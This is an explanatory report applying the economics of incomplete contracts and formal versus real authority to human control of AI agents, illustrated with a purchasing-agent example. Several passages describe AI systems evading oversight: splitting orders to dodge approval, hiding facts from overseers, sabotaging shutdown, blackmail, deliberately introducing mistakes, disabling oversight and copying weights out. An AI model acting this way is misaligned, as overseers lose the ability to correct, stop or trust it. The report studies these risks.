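# Residual control rights, formal and real authority, and human control over AI

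## What do residual control, formal authority and real authority mean?

Residual control, formal authority and real authority are terms from the economics of organisation, which studies how firms divide decisions among owners, managers and employees. A residual control right is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to reverse someone else's. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, regardless of who holds the right to decide. Economists developed these ideas between the 1950s and the 1990s to explain why one firm buys another and why people in charge often approve whatever their subordinates propose. Researchers in law, economics and computer science now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), where people usually keep a right to correct or stop a system that may have more information than they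 do about the decision.

### A firm and its purchasing agent

Suppose that a company making water pumps hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The agent reads stock levels, compares suppliers, negotiates by email and places orders. Its instructions are to keep every part in stock at the lowest cost, buying from approved suppliers only. The company keeps two rights for itself: its head of purchasing may veto any order, and she may shut the agent down. That makes the company the overseer, the party with formal authority over an AI system. (Economic models call this party the principal and whoever acts for it the agent, a usage much older than AI agents.)

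Suppose a supplier of seals offers a 12 per cent discount to buyers who commit for three years, and the instructions do not cover long commitments. The instructions are an incomplete contract, which is an agreement, or an AI system's specified objective, that does not settle what should happen in every circumstance. The residual control right is the right to decide what happens in the circumstances left open. Here the company holds that right, because it owns the money, the accounts and the factory and has not signed away the decision about long commitments.

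Formal authority covers more than residual control rights do. The head of purchasing may refuse an order even if it follows the instructions to the letter, so her veto covers decisions the contract foresaw as well as those it left open. Aghion and Tirole (1997) point out in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that such authority can come from owning an asset, or from an explicit or implicit contract that assigns particular decisions to someone. The shutdown right is the part of the overseer's formal authority that covers stopping the system.

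Now suppose she finds the three-year commitment among 300 orders waiting for approval. She has the agent's short justification but no price forecast of her own, and she has a meeting in ten minutes. She approves it. She had the right to decide throughout, but the agent determined the result, so it had real authority over this order. Approving a proposal without the information needed to judge it is called rubber-stamping.

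Corrigibility is a property of the AI system, not the overseer. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) applied the word to a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set four minimum conditions. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive the people in charge. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, so a corrigible purchasing agent would tell someone if the approval screen stopped working. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems, so if it starts helper programs to negotiate with suppliers, those must obey the same stop command. Nayebi (2026) described corrigibility as a modest safety target, since it requires only that a system stay open to correction, not that anyone specify all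 of human value. A company can hold a valid right to shut down a system that is not corrigible, because the right exists in contracts and law, whatever the software is disposed to do.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one real software project that divided rights as the pump company did. A human operator delegated the writing of code and much of its technical review to AI agents. The operator kept control over what entered production and what became a lasting part of the project's shared context, and kept production data out of the agents' reach. The operator did not try to read every line, but kept control at the points where the agents' output became permanent or consequential.

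### Where the terms come from

The modern definition of authority goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) distinguishes the employment contract from the sales contract and examines what limits a rational employment contract would put on the employer's authority. Simon says a boss exercises authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does. This authority depends on the worker's consent, which generally covers only some "area of acceptance". An AI system has no employment contract or wage, so its compliance has to come from its design and training, and corrigibility plays the role that acceptance plays in Simon's definition.

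The observation that control can shift away from those who formally hold it is older still. Aghion and Tirole trace their approach to the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that a bureaucracy's officials do not own the means of administration but may still have substantial control over how it runs.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), traces residual control to the summer of 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman tried to work out why a firm would ever buy another firm instead of signing a contract with it. Their first answer, an employer's authority to choose an employee's task, was not enough, because a customer can have the same kind of authority without buying the supplier if its contract lets it choose how many widgets to buy at prices agreed beforehand. They made progress once they stopped assuming that the contract covered everything and asked who decides the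 matters it didn't cover.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the others. They defined ownership of an asset as the purchase of the residual rights over it. In their simplest example, a publisher has contracted with a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. If new information makes another print run profitable and the contract doesn't provide for one, the owner of the press has the right to decide whether to print it. Grossman and Hart used this distinction to build a theory of which firm should own which assets. The theory is based on the danger of hold-up, in which one firm invests in a relationship and its partner then exploits its dependence.

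Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the owner's right to the power to exclude other people from the asset. An owner can therefore dismiss some workers and keep everything else, whereas a customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with all of the firm's people and assets together. A right to shut down an AI agent is also a power to exclude. If the pump company owns its supplier records and ordering accounts, it can lock the agent out and have someone else continue the work. If it rents purchasing as a complete service, it may also lose the records when it ends the service.

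Grossman and Hart wrote that they did not distinguish between ownership and control, and in their model the owner has "the right and power" to make the decision the contract leaves open. Aghion and Tirole separated the right to decide from the power to decide. They argued that a principal with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate, but will refrain when the subordinate is much better informed and their objectives are not too opposed. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects. The main variable in Aghion and Tirole's formal model is how much effort each side puts into becoming informed.

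Both ideas now appear in work on AI agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes designing residual control rights for them, so that an agent keeps decisions that are routine, computation-heavy or too urgent for a person, and hands over a decision when it is uncertain. That last rule might fail in the seal order, because an agent that sees a 12 per cent saving may not register any uncertainty. *Delegation Rights* (2026) examines agents that act through a person's online accounts. The user may have the formal right to use an account while the platform keeps practical authority over whether software may use it on the user's behalf. If a supplier's ordering website barred automated buyers, the supplier would have this practical authority over the pump company's agent, whatever the company had decided.

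### Contracts and AI objectives

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield propose treating an AI system's objective as a kind of contract. A reward function scores the system's actions in each situation, and training teaches the system to score well. An ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice, neither a contract this complete nor a reward function that scores every action as intended exists. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle a group of targets collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, and match the reasons why contracts are incomplete with reasons why rewards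 go wrong.

The simplest reason is that nobody thinks of everything. For example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across an empty room but includes no penalty for breakage. When a vase is later in the way, the robot knocks it over. Parties also leave out terms because finding and drafting them takes too much effort, and designers skip contingencies for the same reason. The pump company could have written a rule on the length of commitments for each of several thousand parts, but nobody thought it was worth a month of work.

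Other terms would not work however much effort went into drafting them. A court cannot enforce a clause about something it can neither observe nor verify, and an engineer cannot implement a reward if the learning problem behind it has no known solution. Designers of a self-driving car can reasonably reward it for arriving fast without speeding or crashing, but they struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. Drawing on the economics of incentives, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that a strong reward for the measurable part of a job can make the unmeasurable part worse, as when schools pay teachers by test scores and the teachers teach to the test.

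Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract deliberately. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to have better information later. Designers can also release a system with a provisional reward and plan to revise it. The pump company might launch its agent with a crude cost target, plan to correct it after the first quarter, and bear the risk of whatever the agent buys before then.

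Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that strategic behaviour is the cause that carries over least easily to AI, because designers do not bargain with machines over the reward, but they offer two counterparts. First, engineers sometimes withhold information from a system on purpose. For example, a classifier that cannot tell which dataset an example came from may generalise better to new data. Second, a robot more advanced than the systems of 2018 could predict that its reward will be rewritten and withhold information to prevent the change.

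This last case raises an objection to the whole parallel, because an AI system gets its goal from its designers, while an employee arrives with her own interests and has to be paid to serve her employer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the system and its designers still come into conflict as soon as the stated reward departs from what people want, because the system then acts on the reward. They call such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system could also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

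Employees and robots also differ in how much they leave to residual control. A person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase even if her contract never mentions vases, because courts, custom, reputation and shame supply the missing term. A robot that has only its reward lacks these implied terms, so its overseer has more left to decide.

That contrast is probably weaker for agents built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and can often guess what a company would object to. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that training leaves a model's goals opaque, so nobody can be sure what it is optimising. They cite a model that, after researchers trained it further to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. They add that agents that shop for people may depart from the buyer's preferences,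 as if the buyer had made a mistake. A lawyer can read an incomplete contract and find the gap. The pump company can read its instructions to the agent, but it cannot read what the agent has learned to pursue in the same way.

### How a formal right can fail to decide anything

An overseer may hold an undisputed right to veto an AI system's actions and shut it down, yet the right may change nothing. She may not know when to use it, the system may prevent its use, or the losses from using it may be too great. This grouping is the report's own, and it combines problems that economists and AI researchers mostly treat separately. It also assumes that someone clearly holds the right. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, treats as unsettled who may interrupt an AI agent, what may trigger an interruption, and who is liable for a wrongful stop.

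In the seal order, the person approving does not know enough to judge the proposal, and Aghion and Tirole explain why approving it can still be sensible. A principal who cannot tell good projects from bad does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly, provided their interests do not diverge too far. Overload makes the problem worse, because a principal with too many decisions has little time to learn about any of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same difficulty with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. Adding a second AI system to check the first is of limited help. In the case study of AI-written software, adding another reviewing agent shifted part of the problem to the operator, who then had to judge what evidence the reviewer had and how much weight to give its verdict.

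The theories of the firm offer least on prevention, the failure in which a system stops people from exercising control over it. Soares and colleagues list what a sufficiently capable system might do about a shutdown button: disable the code behind it, physically block it, manipulate the people who would press it, or build new agents that have no button. The purchasing agent might split a large order into pieces too small to need approval. It might also hide the facts that would have prompted a veto. The head of purchasing would then look merely ignorant, but more diligence may not help her. Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal with formal authority can always overrule, and Hart's remedy for a manager who disobeys is that the owner can fire her. Both assume that a dismissal works. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's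 Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These results show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. A separate family of models, built around an off switch, examines whether a capable system would have a general reason to act this way.

The cost of overruling is what the overseer loses by reversing or stopping an activity already under way, and it can deter even an overseer who is well informed and has a working off switch. Suppose the head of purchasing learns after six months that the purchasing agent has been favouring a poor supplier. The staff who used to place orders have left, 200 deliveries are outstanding and the assembly line has four days of stock, so stopping the agent would stop the factory. Hart describes a similar problem with a human manager. A power plant gains little by buying the coal mine next door if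 the mine's manager is indispensable, because she can demand a huge pay rise for doing as the new owner asks. The purchasing agent doesn't have to demand anything to be kept running, because the company depends on it.

Much depends on when the veto comes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) holds that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough when those actions are irreversible, such as financial transactions or emails to third parties, and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In such cases it calls for confirmation before high-impact actions and, where technically feasible, a way to undo them. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that rollbacks will always be possible, and notes that frequent checks reduce the autonomy that made the agent worth deploying. For the pump company, a veto before the seal order goes out causes an afternoon's delay, but a veto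 a month later means breaking a three-year contract.

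## Who should decide what a contract leaves open?

The pump company could decide about the three-year seal contract because it owned the money and the accounts. Whether it was the best party to hold that right is a separate question, which Grossman, Hart and Moore asked about firms in general. Hart says residual control rights are like any other good in that some ways of dividing them are more efficient than others. In property-rights theory, the best division depends on what people do long before any dispute, while they are still deciding how much to depend on each other.

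### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart's main example is a power plant built next to a coal mine to burn the mine's coal. The two firms sign a long-term contract on quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash becomes the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out, so the mine's owner is free to deliver it.

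The firms can renegotiate, but the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because hauling coal from another mine would cost the plant a lot. This is called hold-up, and the mine's owner can do it because they hold the residual right to choose which coal to dig.

Hart assumes that the plant's owner foresees the hold-up but not the ash problem. The owner therefore takes precautions at the start, perhaps by building at an equal distance from several mines and paying more for transport. In the theory, the loss comes from these precautions. When the ash problem appears, the two sides agree that the mine will supply whichever coal is better for the two firms together, and the haggling affects only who gets the money.

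If the plant buys the mine beforehand, it can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses, so it can safely build next door. The purchase also turns the mine's former owner into an employee. If she thinks of a cheaper way to run the mine, she now needs permission to try it, and the plant's owner can demand part of the savings in return. Knowing this, she will put less effort into coming up with ideas.

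Grossman and Hart argue that a new owner cannot make a binding promise to leave the manager alone. The parties could not list the residual rights in advance, so they cannot list the occasions for holding back either. This argument addresses a puzzle about the size of firms. If the promise were binding, a buyer could keep the old price for coal, pay the manager her division's whole profit, and step in only when stepping in would help. A merged firm would then always do at least as well as two separate firms, and it would be hard to see why the economy contains more than one.

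The argument also depends on investments that the parties cannot specify in a contract. Otherwise the mine's owner could pay the plant's owner up front to build next door, and ownership would make no difference. The parties may well be able to contract on the location, but they would find it harder to specify a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently, and harder still to specify how much effort the manager should put into looking for improvements.

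### A worked case

A small numerical example shows how much ownership can matter. It follows the simplified model in Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, where each party receives what it could get alone plus half of what the two gain by agreeing.

The plant invests an amount x in fitting its boiler to the mine's coal, and the manager invests y in better ways of mining it. The investments cost x²/2 and y²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. If the two later agree, the plant's investment returns 1 per unit and the manager's returns 2. If they don't, whoever owns the mine can still get 80 per cent of the return on its own investment, and the other party gets nothing.

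The total surplus is highest when the plant and the manager each invest until the next unit costs as much as it returns. With these cost curves, the next unit costs x for the plant and y for the manager, so the best investments are x = 1 and y = 2. The plant's investment then yields a surplus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the manager's yields 4 − 2 = 2, for a total of 2.5.

Now suppose the plant owns the mine. Alone, it could get 0.8x. Together, it and the manager get x + 2y, so agreement adds 0.2x + 2y, which they split equally. The plant receives 0.8x + 0.1x + y, or 0.9x + y, and the manager receives 0.1x + y. One more unit of investment brings the plant 0.9, so it invests 0.9. The manager receives only 1 of the 2 that each unit of her investment creates, so she invests 1.0.

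If the manager owns the mine instead, she could get 1.6y alone, and agreement adds x + 0.4y. She receives 1.8y + 0.5x and invests 1.8. The plant receives 0.5x + 0.2y and invests 0.5.

| Owner of the mine | Plant invests | Manager invests | Surplus from plant's investment | Surplus from manager's investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.495 | 1.500 | 1.995 |
| Manager | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.375 | 1.980 | 2.355 |
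| Best possible | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 2.500 |

The manager should own the mine, because the total is then about 2.36 rather than 2.00. The parties always agree, so nobody leaves with the 80 per cent in either case. That alternative still affects what they invest, because the bargaining starts from it. Grossman and Hart note the same oddity in their own model, where half the weight in each manager's investment decision falls on an outcome that never occurs.

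Moore's general condition is that each party invests until the cost of the last unit equals half its return inside the relationship plus half its return outside. Owning an asset raises the outside return, so it encourages the owner to invest, and taking the asset away discourages the other party. Here, making a party the owner raises the surplus by 0.12 times the square of that party's return per unit, which is 0.12 for the plant and 0.48 for the manager. The asset should therefore go to the party whose investment responds more to ownership and creates more value. If the plant's return were above 2, the plant should own the mine. Neither arrangement reaches a surplus of 2.5, because only one party can own the mine.

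Grossman and Hart also state the rule in terms of the decision the contract leaves open. If one firm hardly cares how that decision turns out, the other firm should control it. If each firm cares mostly about what happens to its own assets, the two should stay independent.

### When the manager is indispensable

In the worked case, the plant could dismiss the manager and still keep 80 per cent of its return. Now suppose that nobody else can run the mine. If talks fail, the mine yields the plant nothing, so the plant is in the same position as if it had never bought the mine. It receives 0.5x + y and invests 0.5, while the manager, as an employee, still invests only 1.0. Buying the mine has weakened the manager's incentive without strengthening the plant's, and the total falls to 1.875.

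This holds however valuable the plant's investment is. Suppose the return on that investment rises from 1 to 4 per unit. If the manager is replaceable, the plant should clearly own the mine, since the total is then 9.42, compared with 7.98 if she owns it. If she is indispensable, the total is only 7.50 when the plant owns the mine and still 7.98 when she does.

Hart and Moore prove that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. A person is indispensable if, without them, the asset adds nothing to the return on anyone else's investment. If a manager is indispensable to a mine, anyone else who wants to benefit from the mine has to reach an agreement with the manager anyway, so giving the mine to someone else only adds another person whose consent they need.

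It can be best for an indispensable person to own an asset even if that person invests nothing. Hart and Moore imagine a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon, who is the only customer. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later reach agreement with both of the others. An equal three-way split would give him 80, which is less than his cost, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the 240 equally, and the chef's 120 covers his cost. The chef could also own the yacht himself, as long as he is the only one investing. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 learning the history of the islands, which would add another 240. If either the chef or the skipper owned the yacht, the other would not invest, so both invest only if the tycoon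 owns it.

By the same reasoning, one person should own assets that are useless apart. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull, everyone else would have to bargain with both of them. If every party is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference. In the coal case, the plant would then invest 0.5 and the manager 1.0 whoever owned the mine.

### What the model takes for granted

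These results all assume that owners can exercise their rights in practice. Grossman and Hart suppose that the decision left open by the contract takes no special skill to carry out, and that the owner can choose among many subordinates to do it, none of whom is in a position to refuse. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce the allocation of control they agreed on, and they rule out secret sales of the asset. These assumptions are much milder for a coal mine than for an AI system that might resist its owner.

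They also assume that both sides know the same things when they renegotiate. The plant and the manager can each see the ash problem and what the other has invested, although neither could prove it in court. Hart and Moore admit that an employer in their model never has to tell an employee what to do, because the employee works it out himself. They also admit that the model cannot explain why owners delegate decisions.

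The parties must also be able to pay each other freely. In the worked case, the plant is better off by 0.92 if it owns the mine, and the manager is better off by 1.28 if she does, so at the start she can pay the plant enough to give up the mine. A manager without savings could not make that payment. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied this problem in 1992 and found reasons to let control shift with circumstances.

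The model's predictions are most sensitive to its bargaining rule. Moore reports that de Meza and Lockwood changed this rule in 1998 and found that the predictions can change radically. In the coal case, suppose the two sides split the whole return equally unless one of them could do better alone, in which case the other pays just enough to match that alternative. When the manager owns the mine, her alternative is worth more than half the total, so she receives 1.6 per unit and invests 1.6. The plant keeps everything above that, so it gets the full return on its own investment and invests the efficient amount, 1.0. Under this rule, her ownership improves the plant's incentives even though the plant owns nothing. If the plant owns the mine, its alternative is too small to affect the split, and it invests just 0.5. The manager should still own the mine, mainly because she invests more as its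 owner, but nearly a quarter of the gain now comes from the plant's larger investment.

The results also depend on what happens after the investment. Schmitz, in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, allows for effort at that stage that the other side cannot monitor, and finds that this may overturn central conclusions of the theory. Hart and Moore themselves note that if people tend to invest too much, hold-up becomes useful, and it may be better to keep assets away from indispensable people. Holmström (1998), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that the Hart–Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Firms own most of the assets that the theory is meant to cover.

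### Could a cleverer contract replace ownership?

A deeper objection is that the parties may not need ownership at all. To give the plant a strong position in later bargaining, the contract could simply let the plant make the mine a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That would protect the plant's investment, but the plant would capture every saving the manager found. Hart considers solving this by letting the manager own the mine, so that she could threaten to sell the coal elsewhere. He then explains how the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that even her ownership is unnecessary.

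Their device is a game that the parties write into the contract. The manager announces her cost of supplying low-ash coal, and the plant pays her according to a formula based on that figure. The plant may also challenge the figure. Suppose her true cost is 10 a tonne and she announces 14 to get more money. The plant challenges and claims that the cost is 10. She pays a large fine to a third party and must then say whether she will supply at 12, halfway between the two figures. She gains by supplying at 12, so she agrees, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. Had her cost really been 14, she would have refused, and the plant would have had to pay a fine. The plant therefore challenges only false figures, and she does best to tell the truth. No court has to find out her cost, and the parties can set the formula to give her the same incentives as owning the mine would.

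Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued generally that the cost of describing future events, or even the inability to foresee them, need not prevent an optimal contract, as long as the parties can forecast how likely various payoffs are. The result holds if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and it still holds with renegotiation if they are risk averse. Maskin and Tirole point out that the literature already assumes the parties can make such calculations. The power plant cannot name the impurity, but it works out what hold-up will cost it, and a party that can do that calculation should also be able to play the game.

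Hart and Moore's reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), appeared right after it in the same issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*. They built a rigorous model of why contracts are incomplete, and Ilya Segal published a similar result that year. Hart later explained that this defense assumes both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties, and can always renegotiate after any procedure in the contract has ended. He called these assumptions strong and wrote that he was not very comfortable with them.

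The dispute was more about foundations than results. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) said he had no quarrel with the literature's conceptual achievements, which he called valuable. Tirole (1999) also saw a tension between full rationality and the cost of writing contracts, and argued that models with complete contracts might explain authority and ownership after all. In 2014, Moore conceded that after 25 years there was still no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete.

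Hart's answer is mostly practical. He knows of no real contract that uses a Maskin–Tirole game, and he thinks judges would have learned to enforce such games by now if the games solved the problem. He concludes that people are not as fully rational as these models require. In 2008 he and Moore developed another theory, in which people judge what is fair by the original contract. A party who feels badly treated retaliates by cutting corners in ways that no court can punish. In this theory, giving one party discretion has a drawback that the earlier models left out, because the other party may resent how that discretion is used.

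Hart tested this in the laboratory with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Students played buyers and sellers of a good that was worth 20 to the buyer and usually cost the seller 10, but occasionally 16. Buyers could offer a fixed price, which ruled out trade when the cost was high, or a flexible contract that let them choose the price later, up to 16. Sellers competed for the contract, which pushed the fixed price, or the bottom of the flexible range, down to about 10. Sellers could then lower the quality, at a small cost to themselves and a large one to the buyer. Buyers chose the fixed price a significant fraction of the time, and it earned them more. If sellers had been fully rational, they would never have lowered the quality, and buyers should always have preferred flexibility. But sellers often lowered it under flexible contracts, even though buyers paid more than 10 when the cost was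 low, and rarely did so under fixed prices.

### Evidence that ownership affects investment

Hart cites George Baker and Thomas Hubbard's 2003 and 2004 papers on American trucking, and a 2002 paper by Christopher Woodruff, as field evidence that ownership affects investments outside the contract. He claims support only for that link, so it remains open whether the gains are divided as the model assumes. Trucking suits the theory well because a driver who does not own the truck has less reason to take care of the engine, and a company cannot usefully require careful driving in his contract if it has no way to check. An on-board computer that records how he drives makes that requirement enforceable and removes a reason for him to own the truck. As VoxEU explains, the theory implies that ownership of trucks should shift to trucking companies once the trucks carry such computers.

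Private prisons show what a contractor can do with what a contract leaves open. American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in some detail. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that the contracts leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards. A private company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards who handle violence badly, whereas a government that owns the prison can forbid such hiring. They cited some evidence of more violence in private prisons, and Hart adds a 2016 report by the US Department of Justice. Differences between the inmates may partly explain such findings. Hart and his colleagues judged the case for private ownership weak for maximum-security prisons but stronger for halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem and a warden's new ideas about rehabilitation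 may be worth more.

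## Does owning an AI system give control over it?

A power plant can buy a coal mine but not the mine's manager. Property-rights theory depends on this division between things, which people can own and sell, and human skill, which stays with the person who has it. An AI system resembles both. Legally it is software that somebody owns, but it can choose suppliers, write emails and spend money as an employee would.

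### Who owns the parts of an AI system?

The pump company owns only some of the assets its purchasing agent depends on. The developer usually owns the model's weights, which are the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer or a cloud provider owns the computers that run the model. The pump company owns its purchase records and its money. It also has accounts on its suppliers' websites, but the suppliers own the sites and set the terms of use.

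The owner of the weights has the broadest rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein write that under current law AI systems are the property of whoever creates them. The owner may copy, constrain, modify or destroy a system at will, and the law protects the owner against anyone who interferes. A customer who rents the model has none of these rights. The pump company can lock the agent out of its accounts, but it cannot retrain the model or stop the developer from withdrawing it. Hadfield and Koh note that commercial developers let customers adjust a model with their own data, and that some publish the weights for anyone to download and change. If the pump company ran a downloaded model on its own computers, it could alter or delete that copy but would have no power over anyone else's.

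Hold-up works between the company and the developer as it did between the plant and the mine. Once the company has spent two years fitting its purchasing to one model, the developer can raise the price. Both sides are firms and the asset is not a person, so the theory applies unchanged. What ownership achieves is less clear when the asset may not do what its owner wants.

### An asset that does an employee's work

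Older theories of the firm, such as Ronald Coase's and Oliver Williamson's, defined a firm by the employer's authority over people. Hart contrasts them with property-rights theory, in which an owner has power over employees only because she can keep the assets and hire someone else, so she has little power over a manager she cannot replace.

In 1994, Hart and Moore based a theory of debt on the same limit. An entrepreneur borrows money for a project that needs her skills. No contract can force her to keep working, so once she has the money she can threaten to quit unless the lender accepts a smaller repayment. The lender's main protection is the right to seize the project's assets. The lender anticipates her threat and lends less, so some worthwhile projects get no money.

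An AI system's skill is in its weights, which the owner can sell or copy to another computer. The system has no legal right to quit and no other employer to go to. A company that owns its AI system would therefore seem to be in a stronger position than any employer, because it would own the skill needed to run the business as well as the physical assets.

But owning the skill does not guarantee that the owner can use it. A human manager withholds her skill by leaving, but an AI system could do so by working badly. Salib and Goldstein cite staged tests in which researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Although the developer owned the models' weights throughout, some models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, or copied what they took to be their own weights to outside servers.

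### When can an owner replace an AI system?

Whether an owner can replace an AI system depends on what is wrong with it. If a server fails, or one running copy of the purchasing agent loses track of its orders, the company can start another copy with the same skill. The company therefore doesn't depend on any single copy the way employers depend on some human managers.

Now suppose training rewarded the agent for completing orders quickly, and it learned to favour suppliers who answer emails within minutes, even when their parts are worse. If the company shuts it down and starts a fresh copy, the copy will favour the same suppliers. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies with identical goals as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. Hadfield and Koh point out that even copies that don't coordinate make the same mistakes at the same time, so the mistakes don't average out within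 a firm or across an economy. They cite automated trading, which probably worsened the 2010 Flash Crash, when shares lost about a trillion dollars in value in 15 minutes.

A useful replacement therefore needs comparable skill and different objectives. The owner of the weights can try to retrain the system. A customer can switch to another developer's model, although that model may have the same fault if its developer used similar data and methods. In the worked case, the plant could dismiss the mine's manager and keep 80 per cent of the return on its own investment. For an AI system with bad objectives, the equivalent figure is the share the owner would keep after switching to a system with better objectives, which can't be inferred from how little it costs to copy a system.

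Salib and Goldstein expect owners to switch to a system whose goals are closer to their own whenever they can. A system whose goals overlap 40 per cent with its owner's is worth much less than one whose goals overlap 80 per cent, and software companies already routinely retire faulty versions.

### "Selling the firm" to an AI

When an agent knows more about a project than the principal does, economists' standard remedy is to sell him the project. He pays a lump sum and keeps everything the project earns, so he has an incentive to make the most productive choices. This works if he can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk.

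Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what it would mean to sell a firm to an AI system. They treat ownership as a way of setting someone's reward, because an owner's reward is the profit she can make by deciding how to use the asset. In their reading, selling the firm to a robot means giving it the true human utility function, a complete measure of how much people value every outcome. Nobody can write that function down, so they suggest moving towards it by rewarding a system for the wider results of its work as well as for its narrow task.

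Their example is a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its designers could also reward it for the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting employees, and avoiding bad publicity. When Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company on all of these measures. The broader reward would have discouraged the error even if nobody had thought to forbid it. In the same way, the pump company could reward its purchasing agent for the company's profit over several years. The agent would then have to weigh the 12 per cent discount on seals against the chance that the company won't need as many in the third year.

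Selling a firm to a person works because the person wants the profit. If the purchasing agent received legal title to the pump company, its objective would still be to buy parts cheaply, and it would have the right to run the whole company for that purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would instead change the agent's goal and leave the right to decide with people.

The broader reward also has weaknesses. One tagged photograph has so little effect on a network's revenue that an agent might learn nothing from it in training. A company's results also leave out harm to people who are not its customers, so an agent with the company's full objective could still be a bad agent for everyone else.

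### How far does the comparison with firms hold?

A developer chooses what to train an AI system to do, whereas a mine's owner has to take a manager as she is. A developer with full control over the result could prevent hold-up by the system by building one that never bargained with its owner. It could also build one that bargained hard with everyone else. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do better in a negotiation if they send someone less desperate to agree, and that a company could design an AI agent with that preference. If both sides did so, they might fail to reach deals that would have benefited both.

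Developers do not have that much control. They choose the reward, but cannot be sure what a system has learned to pursue. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behave as if they had consistent preferences, and other work that questions whether those preferences are stable or can be steered. They conclude that economists cannot simply relabel the worker in their models as an AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that correcting an objective later may resemble renegotiating a contract. An employer who wants to change an employee's contract has to offer her at least as much as she gets under the old one. A capable AI system might likewise need to be "bought out" of its first reward, with an offer that is at least as good when measured by that reward. A designer who expects to make corrections should therefore choose a first reward that will be easy to replace.

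A bigger difference between an AI system and a human manager is the incentive to invest. In property-rights theory, the reason to give the manager the mine is that she will then put effort into improving it. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, but designers can in principle give an AI system a reward that leaves it no reason to shirk. If the plant in the worked case owns both the mine and an AI system that manages it, nobody else can claim a share of the surplus, so the plant pays for the best level of both investments, x = 1 and y = 2. The surplus is then 2.5, which no division of ownership between the plant and a human manager could achieve.

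This would also remove one of the theory's reasons why a single firm doesn't own everything. Hadfield and Koh argue that many of the obstacles to a firm's growth are intrinsic to people and not to AI, and they expect more concentrated industries if AI agents are easier to coordinate and motivate. But people still make investments around an AI system, even if the system itself needs no encouragement. When the plant rents the system from a developer, the developer's incentives matter as the manager's did. The developer will put less effort into adapting the system to this mine if it expects the plant to capture part of the gain, so it still matters who owns what.

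The comparison is weakest on enforcement. If a dismissed manager refuses to leave the mine, a court can fine her and the police can remove her. Courts have no such power over software that can evade their rulings. Salib and Goldstein add that punishment does little to deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down. Making an AI system a legal person would not be enough either. Hadfield and Koh explain that a court could enforce a judgment against the system only if it had assets that the court could seize.

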